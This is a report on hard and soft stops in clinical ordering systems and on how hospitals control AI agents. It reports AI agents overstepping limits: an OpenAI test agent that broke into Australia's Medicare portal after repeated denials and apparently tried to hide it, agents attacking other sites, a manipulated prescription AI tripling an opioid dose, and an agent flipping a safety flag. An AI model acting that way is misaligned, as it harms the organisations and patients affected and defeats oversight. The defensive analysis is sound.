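A soft stop warns a doctor about a risky order but lets her continue, usually after she clicks a button or gives a reason. A hard stop blocks the order. In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) also count a stop as hard if only a third party, such as a pharmacist, can lift it. The maximum dose in an agent's parameter schema is the first kind of hard stop.

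Doctors ignore most soft stops. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system whose pop-up alerts fired 53,106 times a month on its inpatient wards and took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds per alert. The paper also cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts had little value, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easy to miss the few that matter.

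### A near-hard stop on warfarin

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania called this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. That made the interaction a good candidate for a firmer limit on clinicians' orders.

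In August 2006, Strom and his colleagues began testing a "nearly hard stop" alert with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert blocked orders that would combine two interacting drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The control group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, a warning from a pharmacist. The trial measured how often clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

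The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, and 342 of these triggered an alert. In the near-hard-stop group, clinicians did not go ahead with the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial early because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had received a drug late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine states that none of the four came to harm.

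At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The near-hard stop therefore prevented roughly 85 more orders, but it delayed treatment for four patients. Whether the benefit outweighs the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, and the trial's main result covers only orders.

That result can also miss harm to patients, because a doctor who gives up on a drug her patient needs counts as a success if she does not reorder it within ten minutes. The researchers found the delays only by monitoring patients afterwards.

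The ethics board had at first rejected the study because the near-hard stop seemed so clearly better that it would be unethical to withhold it from the control group. When the results came out, the hospitals were using a call from a pharmacist instead of the near-hard stop. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

### Counting orders for the wrong patient

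Wrong-patient orders are hard to study because nobody records most of them. Jason Adelman, a physician who works on patient safety, and his colleagues found a way to count them from the ordering system's data. According to the Joint Commission (2023), which accredits US hospitals, their measure counts orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then places for a different patient. In these cases, the clinician probably had the wrong chart open the first time.

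Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, first tested a measure for detecting wrong-patient orders. Of 223 events it flagged, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. The team then used the measure to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or about 14 a day.

A later randomised trial covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's identifiers and had to click once to continue. A second group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering, and a third had no extra check. The click reduced the odds of a cancelled and re-entered order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

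Typing the patient's details probably works better than clicking because it makes doctors think about who the patient is, while they can click without reading. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) later reported a similar result in one emergency department, where near misses fell by 35% in eight weeks.

These figures count only mistakes that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves. They leave out wrong orders that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to hurt someone. The trial relies on the plausible but unproven assumption that the checks affect both kinds equally.

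### One open record or four

US safety guidance once recommended a stricter limit, allowing clinicians to open only one patient's record at a time. It did so because doctors had reported that after switching records to deal with an interruption, they sometimes stayed in the wrong one and placed orders there.

In *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to systems that allowed either one open record or up to four, and analysed more than 12 million orders. The table gives the number of ordering sessions with a wrong-patient order per 100,000 sessions.

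| Setting | One record | Up to four records |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 |
| Inpatient wards | 185.6 | 185.1 |
| Outpatient clinics | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| All settings | 90.7 | 88.0 |

The limit made no detectable difference in any setting. However, clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions, so the two groups worked more alike than their different limits would suggest. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against imposing the limit on everyone than against the idea that extra open records cause mistakes.

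*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* explains that the SAFER Guides, the US guidance in question, no longer recommend the limit because clinicians reported risky workarounds, such as using a colleague's login to open a second record.

Binding an agent session to one patient differs from restricting a doctor to one record. The doctor can still open the wrong record and order from it, while the model in a bound session has no field in which to name another patient. The trial is therefore not evidence against session binding. The borrowed logins do suggest, however, that staff may give the agent a doctor's account instead if binding makes ordinary work too awkward.

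### Dose limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse enters. A "smart" pump first compares that rate with a drug library, a list of limits for each drug and ward. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* explains that nurses can override a soft limit after confirming the dose, but cannot override a hard limit. Of the older controls, a smart pump's limits are the most similar to a dose range at a tool gateway.

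*The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review of research up to 2019, describes a two-year study in which smart pumps prevented 1,136 errors in an adult intensive care unit, 74 of them among the most severe. The researchers estimated that the pumps could have averted at least 300 adverse events.

ECLIPSE cites a much less favorable study, which surveyed a whole hospital that used ordinary pumps. Researchers found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug, and estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

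The two findings are compatible because a count of intercepted errors includes only the kind a limit can catch, while the hospital survey covered every kind. A stand-alone pump can't detect a rate that is wrong for the patient but within the drug's normal range, because it has no access to the doctor's order. Pumps connected to the prescribing system can compare the rate with the order. A gateway that reads the chart has the same advantage over one that checks only a dose range.

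Nurses can also bypass the library by running the pump in a basic mode that has no dose checks. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that they did this for 13% of infusions from 2014 to 2016, or about 16,000 a year. Staff overrode 73.6% of the alerts that appeared, cancelled the infusion after 23.3% and reprogrammed the pump after 3.1%.

Other hospitals bypassed the library more often. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* reports library use of roughly 65% to 80% in the first year after installation. Dimech, Le Page and colleagues (2012), in *Making drug delivery in the ICU safer*, put the average in the United Kingdom at 50%. Persuading nurses to change can also be difficult. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* includes a study in which failure to use the pump or its library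 was about as common after an improvement programme (11.4%) as before it (11.7%).

Part of the remedy is to choose limits that nurses find workable. At the Royal Marsden hospital in London, a pharmacist and an intensive care consultant built the drug library, and the team kept the limits in line with normal practice so that they would not impede care. A drug library needs the same upkeep as a gateway's list, but somebody also has to install each new version on every pump, and until that happens nurses have a good reason to use the basic mode.

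An agent has no equivalent of the pumps' basic mode if the gateway holds the only credentials for the ordering system. A hospital would lose this advantage over the pumps by giving the agent a second route for urgent cases.

### What the reviews found

Most of the 32 studies that Powers and colleagues reviewed reported that hard stops improved care. Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops worked better in three of them. But according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, none of the studies compared how often patients were harmed under each type.

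Some clinicians found ways around the stops. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, so they avoided that type of note. In another study, researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. An agent that changes a safety flag from "false" to "true" after an error message bypasses the check in a similar way, though without intending to deceive.

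Newer reviews cover alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Dose-range checks did so in six of the seven studies where the reviewers could isolate their effect. Benefits were less common in randomised trials, the stronger design, than in other studies (8 of 13, or 62%, compared with 50 of 56, or 89%). The warfarin trial counts as one of the eight successes, even though an ethics board stopped it, because the review based this count on what doctors prescribed.

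Evidence that patients fare better is weaker. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). This interval is compatible with a substantial benefit or some harm.

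A US government review, AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, is somewhat more favourable. It found moderate evidence that ordering systems with medication alerts reduce errors and weaker evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs. It also found that researchers generally measured benefits and harms in separate studies, which makes the net effect hard to estimate. Hospitals that limit agents could avoid this problem by tracking both delayed treatments and prevented errors from the start.

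### From clinicians to agents

Unnecessary blocks did little harm in the Berlin radiology simulation, where the agents could revise their text immediately, but they matter more when a patient is waiting for a drug. In the warfarin trial, patients waited for treatment even though their doctors had seen the refusal. When an agent's order is refused, a doctor may not see the refusal, so the delay could be longer unless the gateway alerts the doctor on call.

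That person can suffer from alert fatigue too. Powers and colleagues report that alerts appear on 6% to 8% of all orders. If the gateway referred an agent's orders at that rate, 1,000 orders a day would produce 60 to 80 referrals. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take a pharmacist at least two hours. Alert fatigue doesn't affect an agent, so the hospital can apply many automatic checks to its orders, but it should limit those that need a human decision.

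A near-hard stop like the one Strom's team tested would be nearly useless against an agent. Such a stop relies on inconvenience to make a busy doctor consider whether the order is worth the trouble, but an agent can complete an awkward form in seconds and try again with different wording if the first attempt fails. Requiring a reason adds little, because a language model can write a plausible one for almost any order.

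A doctor's override is useful because she may have information the software lacks. She may have just examined the patient, or learned that he has taken both drugs safely for years. An agent has only what it has retrieved from the chart. This is a good argument for making many soft stops hard when an agent places the order, and leaving the override to a clinician.

Requiring an agent to type the patient's initials and age would not stop it from placing an order for the wrong patient. The check works for doctors because they have a patient in mind independently of the open chart. An agent with the wrong chart open would copy the initials and age from that chart, so the check would pass.

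Adelman's method of counting errors relies on the person who made the mistake to notice it, and an agent may never do so. The method could still be useful if a hospital instead counted the agent's orders that a clinician cancels and soon re-enters for another patient or at another dose. The hospital would first have to review a sample by hand, as Adelman's team did, since a doctor may cancel a correct order because the patient's condition has changed. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to build and validate measures of this kind.

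## Agents running in hospitals and health companies

Most AI agents now used in hospitals do administrative tasks, such as sorting IT requests and rescheduling appointments. The evidence on how hospitals control them is much more limited than the evidence from trials of clinicians' orders. It consists of a survey, interviews with executives, vendors' announcements and one company's detailed account of its own agents.

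### How many health organisations use agents

Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports a survey of 250 officials who handle security or AI strategy for health organisations. The survey found that 28% of the organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Seventy-two percent of the officials said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department.

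The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company that stands to gain if hospitals worry about what agents can access, which is one reason to treat the 72% with caution. Another is that "AI tools or agents" could cover anything from a doctor who pastes notes into a chatbot to an unapproved program with access to the health record. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, sensibly advises hospitals to give an agent credentials that work for one task and a limited time.

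Unapproved agents are the bigger danger because staff cannot switch off an agent they don't know about. A tool gateway that holds the only credentials for the ordering system would keep such agents out of that system, unless someone gave them a login.

With 250 respondents, the 28% figure could easily be a few points too high or too low, even if the sample was random. It also shows little about what the agents do, since an agent that only sorts IT requests would count as being in production.

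### Tickets, appointments and reminders

Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital group based in Salt Lake City, uses an agent to sort every incoming IT problem report. The group told Becker's Hospital Review that the agent had handled more than 150,000 reports in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours. If both figures cover the same period, that is about eight minutes per report. In the call centre, other agents cancel, reschedule and confirm patients' appointments. Moving an appointment is a write action that affects a patient, whereas a misdirected IT report wastes a few minutes of someone's time. These agents carry the same risk as in the CareConnect tests, that a booking is valid but on the wrong Friday.

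Yale New Haven Health has an agent that answers, classifies and closes IT requests, according to a Becker's article on agents and kill switches that draws on interviews with hospital leaders. Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) reproduces the article. Advocate Health and ECU Health have built agents for administrative tasks with Epic's Agent Factory, which requires no programming, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026).

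A few hospitals let agents contact patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory’s AI chief ready for agents* describes chatbots at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta that remind patients to fill their prescriptions after they leave hospital. The chatbots also help monitor patients at home and alert a person if a blood pressure reading is outside the safe range. By contrast, the chief medical information officer of WakeMed, in North Carolina, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* that there had always been a human between WakeMed's AI and the patient.

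Hospitals are more cautious about clinical work. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine told Becker's Hospital Review that clinical uses were "still in the first inning" where patient safety is paramount. Northwestern's 11 hospitals have had early success with agents in areas that can tolerate some errors, such as coding and documentation support. Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. In October 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reported that leaders there and elsewhere were still ruling out some uses of AI.

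An agent can get even a simple job wrong without any fault in the model. At Rush, a health system in Chicago, an agent used outdated clinic hours because the hospital's list was two or three days behind, according to the American Medical Association. Staff first mistook the error for an AI hallucination. Like the week-old potassium test, the outdated hours would have passed any schema check.

### Who signs the order

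Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of UCHealth in Colorado, gives the clearest description of a hospital's limits on agents in the article that Awesome Capital reposted. UCHealth uses agents for administrative documentation, patient flow, billing and scheduling. The agents have strict permissions and no access to ordering, and UCHealth keeps full audit logs and an immediate kill switch. Other AI software may prepare an order, but "a clinician must click 'accept'". Zane attributes this limit to regulation, liability and culture rather than to what the models can do.

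These are stated policies, and Zane gave no test results for them. The lack of ordering access is the easiest to confirm. Staff can use an agent's credentials to send an order to a test copy of the record system and check that the system rejects it. The shutoff may not be "immediate", because a revoked token may keep working for several minutes and messages may already be queued. To show that the switch works, UCHealth would have to use it in a drill and count the writes that took effect afterwards.

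Yale New Haven requires a human in the loop for all tools that support clinical decisions or diagnosis. It will let agents do administrative work alone, with periodic audits, once they exceed set benchmarks.

In February 2026, the two largest health record vendors brought their AI tools closer to placing orders. Oracle expanded its Clinical AI Agent to automate the creation of orders for tests, scans, prescriptions and referrals during a visit. Two days later, Epic released AI Charting, which listens to the visit, drafts the note and suggests orders. Becker's Hospital Review reported both releases but doesn't state whether a clinician has to sign each order. A hospital can check whether the software files orders as drafts or as active, and whether any setting lets orders go through unsigned.

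Whether an agent needs a doctor's sign-off also depends on the law, which varies by place. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) describes a US federal incentive to keep a doctor involved. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration updated in January, software isn't regulated as a medical device if a physician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. An agent that ordered drugs on its own would not qualify for this exemption. This gives vendors a strong reason to keep the sign-off, though the guidance doesn't require it. The author is an emergency physician who works for an AI company and wants rules that would let AI do more.

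Utah's experiment with AI prescription renewals shows that a clinician's signature is not required in every case. Fortune (2026) reported in January on doctors' objections to the renewals. In June, the Trump administration backed the experiment and said it was working on a way to regulate independent AI physicians, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians react to White House AI push*. The experiment is a weak precedent for an agent on a ward, because renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is easier to check than writing a new hospital order.

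The Los Angeles Times piece also mentions researchers who manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose, which is some evidence of what can happen when nobody reviews the order. A fixed dose limit outside the model is meant to stop such orders, whether or not anyone has signed them.

The American Medical Association released a framework for clinical agents on 13 October 2026. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it calls for clinicians to define what an agent may do and how much oversight it needs, and to review both as evidence accumulates. This framework too leaves the question open, and it is not binding.

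The hospitals that have described their rules for clinical AI keep a person in charge of each order, mostly by their own choice. How much protection this gives depends on whether that person reads the order before signing it. Clinicians ignore most pop-up alerts, and they may also accept orders without reading them. A hospital could get some idea of whether this is happening by tracking how often its doctors change or reject the orders that the software prepares. If they almost never do, either the orders are very good or the doctors aren't reading them.

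### Planning the off switch before launch

*The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, September 2026) reported that hospital leaders now design an AI tool's kill switch before they launch it. One of them, Hasan Ahmad, a physician at Parkview Health in Indiana, gives his reasons in a podcast summarised in SeamlessMD's *Parkview's ACMIO Dr. Hasan Ahmad*. Before any AI tool goes live, he wants to know who owns it, what number would count as success and what number as failure. He argues that once the tool is running, the contract, the tool's supporters and the money already spent make it much harder to remove.

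His approach comes from managing alerts. One alert at Parkview fired 94,000 times in six months, and clinicians acted on it 1% of the time. The hospital now checks each new alert after 30 and 60 days and retires it if it is still not working by day 90. Its wider review of alerts cut interruptions by more than 100,000 a month.

A 90-day review works well for removing a useless tool, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that is ordering potassium for the wrong patients. Stopping that agent takes a switch that works in seconds and someone on duty with the authority to use it. The failure number could be used for both the review and the shutdown if the gateway also measured it continuously. For example, a hospital might decide that an ordering tool has failed if pharmacists cancel more than 5% of its orders, and have a circuit breaker stop the tool when cancellations pass that limit.

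Tool calls from agents built into the record system may never pass through a gateway that the hospital controls. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to stop an AI that is part of a larger product. A hospital should settle this in the contract and make sure it can turn off order drafting without losing access to the record system.

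A bill introduced in Congress in July would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to halt them. This would do little for a hospital ward with one faulty tool, because halting a model could also cut off every other service that relies on it.

### Nine agents at a health technology company

Maiti gives far more technical detail than any of the hospitals. He is vice-president of trust at Commure, a health technology company, and describes nine agents in production at a company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The agents run on OpenClaw, like those in *Agents of Chaos*, and use Claude as their model. He gives network lists for research and development, operations and security agents. None includes a health record server, so his account is not direct evidence about agents that write in patients' charts.

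His design has four layers: gVisor sandboxes, credential proxies, network allow-lists and measures to help the model recognise untrusted text. The abstract presents all four as deployed, but later sections describe most of the design as the "current migration target". Only simpler controls were running by March 2026.

| Layer | Running by 9 March 2026 | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual machines with separate user accounts | A gVisor sandbox for each agent |
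| Credentials | Files with restricted permissions | A proxy that keeps keys away from the agent |
| Network | Filtering of web addresses and a log of outgoing connections | An allow-list for each type of agent |
| Untrusted text | Five rules in the agent's instructions | The rules, plus labels for the source of each message |

Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated stages span about five weeks, from 3 February, when the machines had no firewall, to an audit on 11 March.

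Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and has an overhead of 20% to 40% on sequential file reads. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the connection delay adds at most 1% to a call, and the agents rarely wait for files. Speed is therefore a poor reason to run agents like these without a sandbox. But Maiti doesn't explain how he measured the overheads, and they could be quite different for a tool that reads thousands of scanned letters.

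### Twelve keys in a start-up file

The audit found serious problems on three of the nine machines. On one, a start-up file contained 12 keys, including credentials for the company's code repository and for the model service. On two, any program on the machine could read the file that held all of the agent's credentials. The third machine had another key for the model service in its start-up file.

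The company fixed these four problems on the day it found them by deleting the keys from the start-up files and restricting access to the others. Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys, which would have been safer because anyone who had already copied one could otherwise still use it. Several less serious findings remained open.

The audit was two days after the company finished its third and most secure machine image, a template for setting up each agent's computer. According to Maiti's table, that version should have kept credentials in restricted files. A likely explanation is that some machines still had older settings, a problem he calls configuration drift. He also found different software versions and security controls across the nine machines. A hospital with agents from several vendors would probably find it even harder to keep them all up to date.

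The auditor was an AI agent with a login to every machine in the fleet, which Maiti acknowledges makes it the most valuable target for an attacker. The company records the auditor's actions in logs that the auditor cannot change, which helps an investigation but does not prevent an attack. Fixed rules are enough to search files for keys and check their permissions, so an ordinary program could do most of this work without a model that an attacker might mislead. Maiti suggests this as a future option.

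### What the mapping of attacks shows

Maiti compares his design with the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos* to show that it works. He claims in the abstract that it covers all eleven, but in his table he lists defences for only nine, one of which he calls partial. He did not repeat the attacks against his own agents.

Six of the nine rely at least partly on sandboxes or network allow-lists, which the company had not yet installed. The other three rely entirely on measures that help the model recognise untrusted text. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle of the four, because it works only if the model follows its instructions. Another weakness is that the five rules are in a file that OpenClaw normally lets the agent edit, so an attacker who misled the agent might get it to delete them.

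The paper is good evidence that a health technology company can leave important keys exposed, and that a simple audit can find them. It does not report how many attacks the controls stopped or any effect on patients, and its author was describing his own work. The four layers have not been tested against an attacker.

### HIPAA's access and audit rules

The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to an agent that handles electronic patient data. Maiti summarises the relevant parts. The access rule allows only authorised people or software programs to reach the data. The audit rule requires a way to record and examine activity in the systems that contain it. Another provision covers data in transit. Hospitals have 60 days to notify people of a breach.

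The access rule covers software as well as people, so a hospital can give an agent its own authorisation instead of having it use a doctor's account. The hospital must then decide what access the agent needs. Lee Schwamm of Yale New Haven worries that agents could violate hospitals' role-based controls on staff. For instance, an agent that serves both a billing clerk and a surgeon might show the clerk information that only the surgeon may read. The gateway can prevent this by checking the permissions of both the agent and the person who made the request.

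For the potassium order, a useful audit log would record which agent made the request and for whom, which results it read, what it ordered and whether the order took effect. The log has to cover reads as well as writes. At 27 tool calls per task, the average in PhysicianBench, 1,000 tasks a day would produce 27,000 entries, which is too many for anyone to read. A program would have to pick out the unusual ones, such as an agent opening the chart of a patient with no appointment or admission.

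HIPAA's access and audit rules protect patient data but don't check whether treatment is safe. A fully authorised agent whose every action is logged could order 400 mEq of potassium instead of 40, or order 40 mEq twice, without breaking those rules. Maiti found no published regulatory guidance on the security of autonomous agents in healthcare. Hospitals' own rules often have a similar gap. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, notes that most of these centres' governance frameworks were designed for AI that advises clinicians rather than AI that acts.

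A hospital may also have a log that meets the audit rule but that no one has ever used to trace a mistake. To test the log, staff could pick one of an agent's writes from last month and try to work out which records the agent had read, who had asked for the write and whether anyone had approved it. If they can trace the write only to a doctor who doesn't remember the order, the hospital needs to give the agent its own account.

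## Incidents involving health data and failed isolation

Bettelheim describes two incidents in which automated software exposed or reached health data, one at a hospital in Ontario and one on an Australian government website. No hospital had connected the software to its health record in either case, so the incidents don't directly test the controls on an agent's tool calls. They are still useful because investigators and officials have published enough detail to work out which controls might have helped.

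### A transcription tool in an Ontario hospital's rounds

On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met by video to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a transcription tool the hospital had not approved, joined without notice and recorded the meeting. The fullest account is *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario that relies on what the hospital reported.

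Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that Otter can scan a user's calendar, join the meetings it finds, transcribe them and send the results to other participants without direct action by the user. These steps form a fixed routine that doesn't need a language model to choose what to do next, although Scassa's title calls the tool "agentic".

The tool got in through the personal calendar of a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation, so it stayed in his calendar after his hospital email account was closed. When he installed Otter on his own device 15 months after leaving, it found the meeting link there.

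Otter recorded the discussion of seven inpatients, including their names, diagnoses and treatment. It then emailed 65 people a summary and access to the transcript. Of these, 53 told the hospital that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

The hospital discovered the recording because of that email. If the tool had sent its notes only to the account holder, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

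The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation and told staff to remove similar software from their devices. This prevented further recordings but didn't delete the data Otter already had. The hospital asked the former doctor to request deletion, but he did not respond. Thirteen months after the meeting, the commissioner's office was still recommending that the hospital contact Otter directly.

The meeting link worked like a credential that never expired, so the most useful control would have been revoking it when the doctor left. The commissioner's office recommended an audit of how the hospital removes departing staff's access, including calendar invitations. It also recommended a virtual lobby, where the host must approve each participant. A lobby would probably have stopped Otter, but only if the host checked the names instead of admitting everyone at once.

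The hospital also set up a firewall to block transcription tools on its premises. The firewall would probably not have prevented this breach, because the tool was using the account of someone who no longer worked there. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* that nobody hacked or forged anything.

### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

The Australian case involved a more capable system. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model as an agent and asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. It could reach public websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent also did not have the hospital-side controls described in earlier sections.

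The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare portal, which blocked it several times before it found a way in, according to *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, a German news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface. The agent had no account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

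OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregate statistics, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more cautious when he announced the breach, saying only that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

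Bettelheim also cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which reported that the agent appeared to try to hide what it had done. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim. The government ordered a rapid review of the incident but released only the recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

Most of the timeline comes from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Dates and times are in eastern Australian time, which puts the breach on 19 June (18 June UTC).

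| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the weakness |
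| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs, after its agents had attacked the technology firm Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. He said OpenAI had delayed the email to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned to send even partial information.

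OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately and to monitor new models more closely during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A hospital can set a deadline for such notices in its contract with a vendor, but it has no contract with an outside company whose agent breaks into its website.

None of these accounts describes anyone stopping the agent, which had probably finished its task long before OpenAI noticed the breach. The weakness in the portal remained after the agent finished, and someone else could have exploited it before Services Australia began repairs in September. The exposure formula in the discussion of kill switches includes detection time, which alone was up to 54 days for OpenAI, so a faster switch would have made no difference.

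### Controls on the agent and the portal

A network allow-list might not have prevented the breach either. The portal publishes Medicare statistics, so it is an obvious address to permit for an agent researching medical spending. A narrower tool, such as one that could download published tables but not send requests written by the agent, would have given better protection.

A circuit breaker could also have worked, because the portal denied the agent access repeatedly before it got in. A rule that stopped the agent after, say, three denials from one site might have ended the attempt and alerted a person. The rule would have to count access denials separately from broken links, which agents often encounter when doing research on the web.

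The portal itself should also have had a control to stop it from carrying out instructions from a member of the public. Hospitals have public websites too, for booking appointments and viewing test results, and a tool gateway protects these only from the hospital's own agents. Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), warned in August that AI agents might find and exploit weaknesses in online services quickly and on a large scale.

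Kwon similarly suggested to the inquiry that Australian organisations invest more in website safeguards. The advice is sound, but it also serves the interests of Kwon's company, whose agents had got into data on at least five Australian government websites.

### Checking that isolation works

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let agents reach real organisations. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one case, in which the test was supposed to be isolated from the internet.

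A hospital should therefore verify its isolation by trying to break it. A configuration file records which connections the hospital meant to block, but only an attempted connection can confirm that the block works. The hospital could run a short script inside each tool's sandbox that attempts three forbidden actions:

1. Connect to an outside server that the hospital controls.
2. Open the chart of an invented patient who does not belong to the session.
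3. Send an order to a test copy of the record system without going through the gateway.

All three should fail. If any succeeds, the software should disable the tool and alert someone.

The script also needs a comparison, because an attempt can fail for the wrong reason. If the outside server is switched off, the first check will pass even when the sandbox has no network restrictions. The hospital should make the same connection from an unrestricted machine and confirm that it succeeds. It should also confirm that an account with permission to open the invented patient's chart can do so.

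A successful check doesn't stay reliable for long. Maiti's audit found different settings on machines that were meant to be alike, so the script should run whenever a tool starts and after every change to the network or software.

Test systems need the same care as live ones. Suppose a hospital tests a new agent on a copy of its patient records but leaves the messenger tool connected to the real text-message service. The agent's orders would stay in the copy, but real patients would receive messages about appointments that didn't exist. Replacing every phone number in the copy with an invented one isn't enough, since an invented number may belong to somebody. The hospital should disconnect the messaging service and confirm that a test message isn't delivered.

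### Why incidents cannot give a failure rate

Estimating how often agents fail in this way requires the number of failures and the number of opportunities for failure, and incident reports rarely give either. OpenAI has reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age, and has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. These figures don't give a useful failure rate because one organisation may have had several incidents, the review was still under way in October, and test runs without the usual safeguards are a poor guide to supervised work in a hospital.

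The number of known failures also depends on whether anyone notices them. The Ontario hospital found its breach because the tool emailed the evidence to staff, and the Medicare breach was discovered through a review prompted by a different attack. Similar incidents without such an email or review may never become public.

Companies may also keep quiet about incidents they know of. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a report by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents. Both said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

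In November, Albanese announced that Australia would require it. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, so the rule has no legal force yet. One of the review's 18 recommendations covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, so it could apply to failures that expose no personal data.

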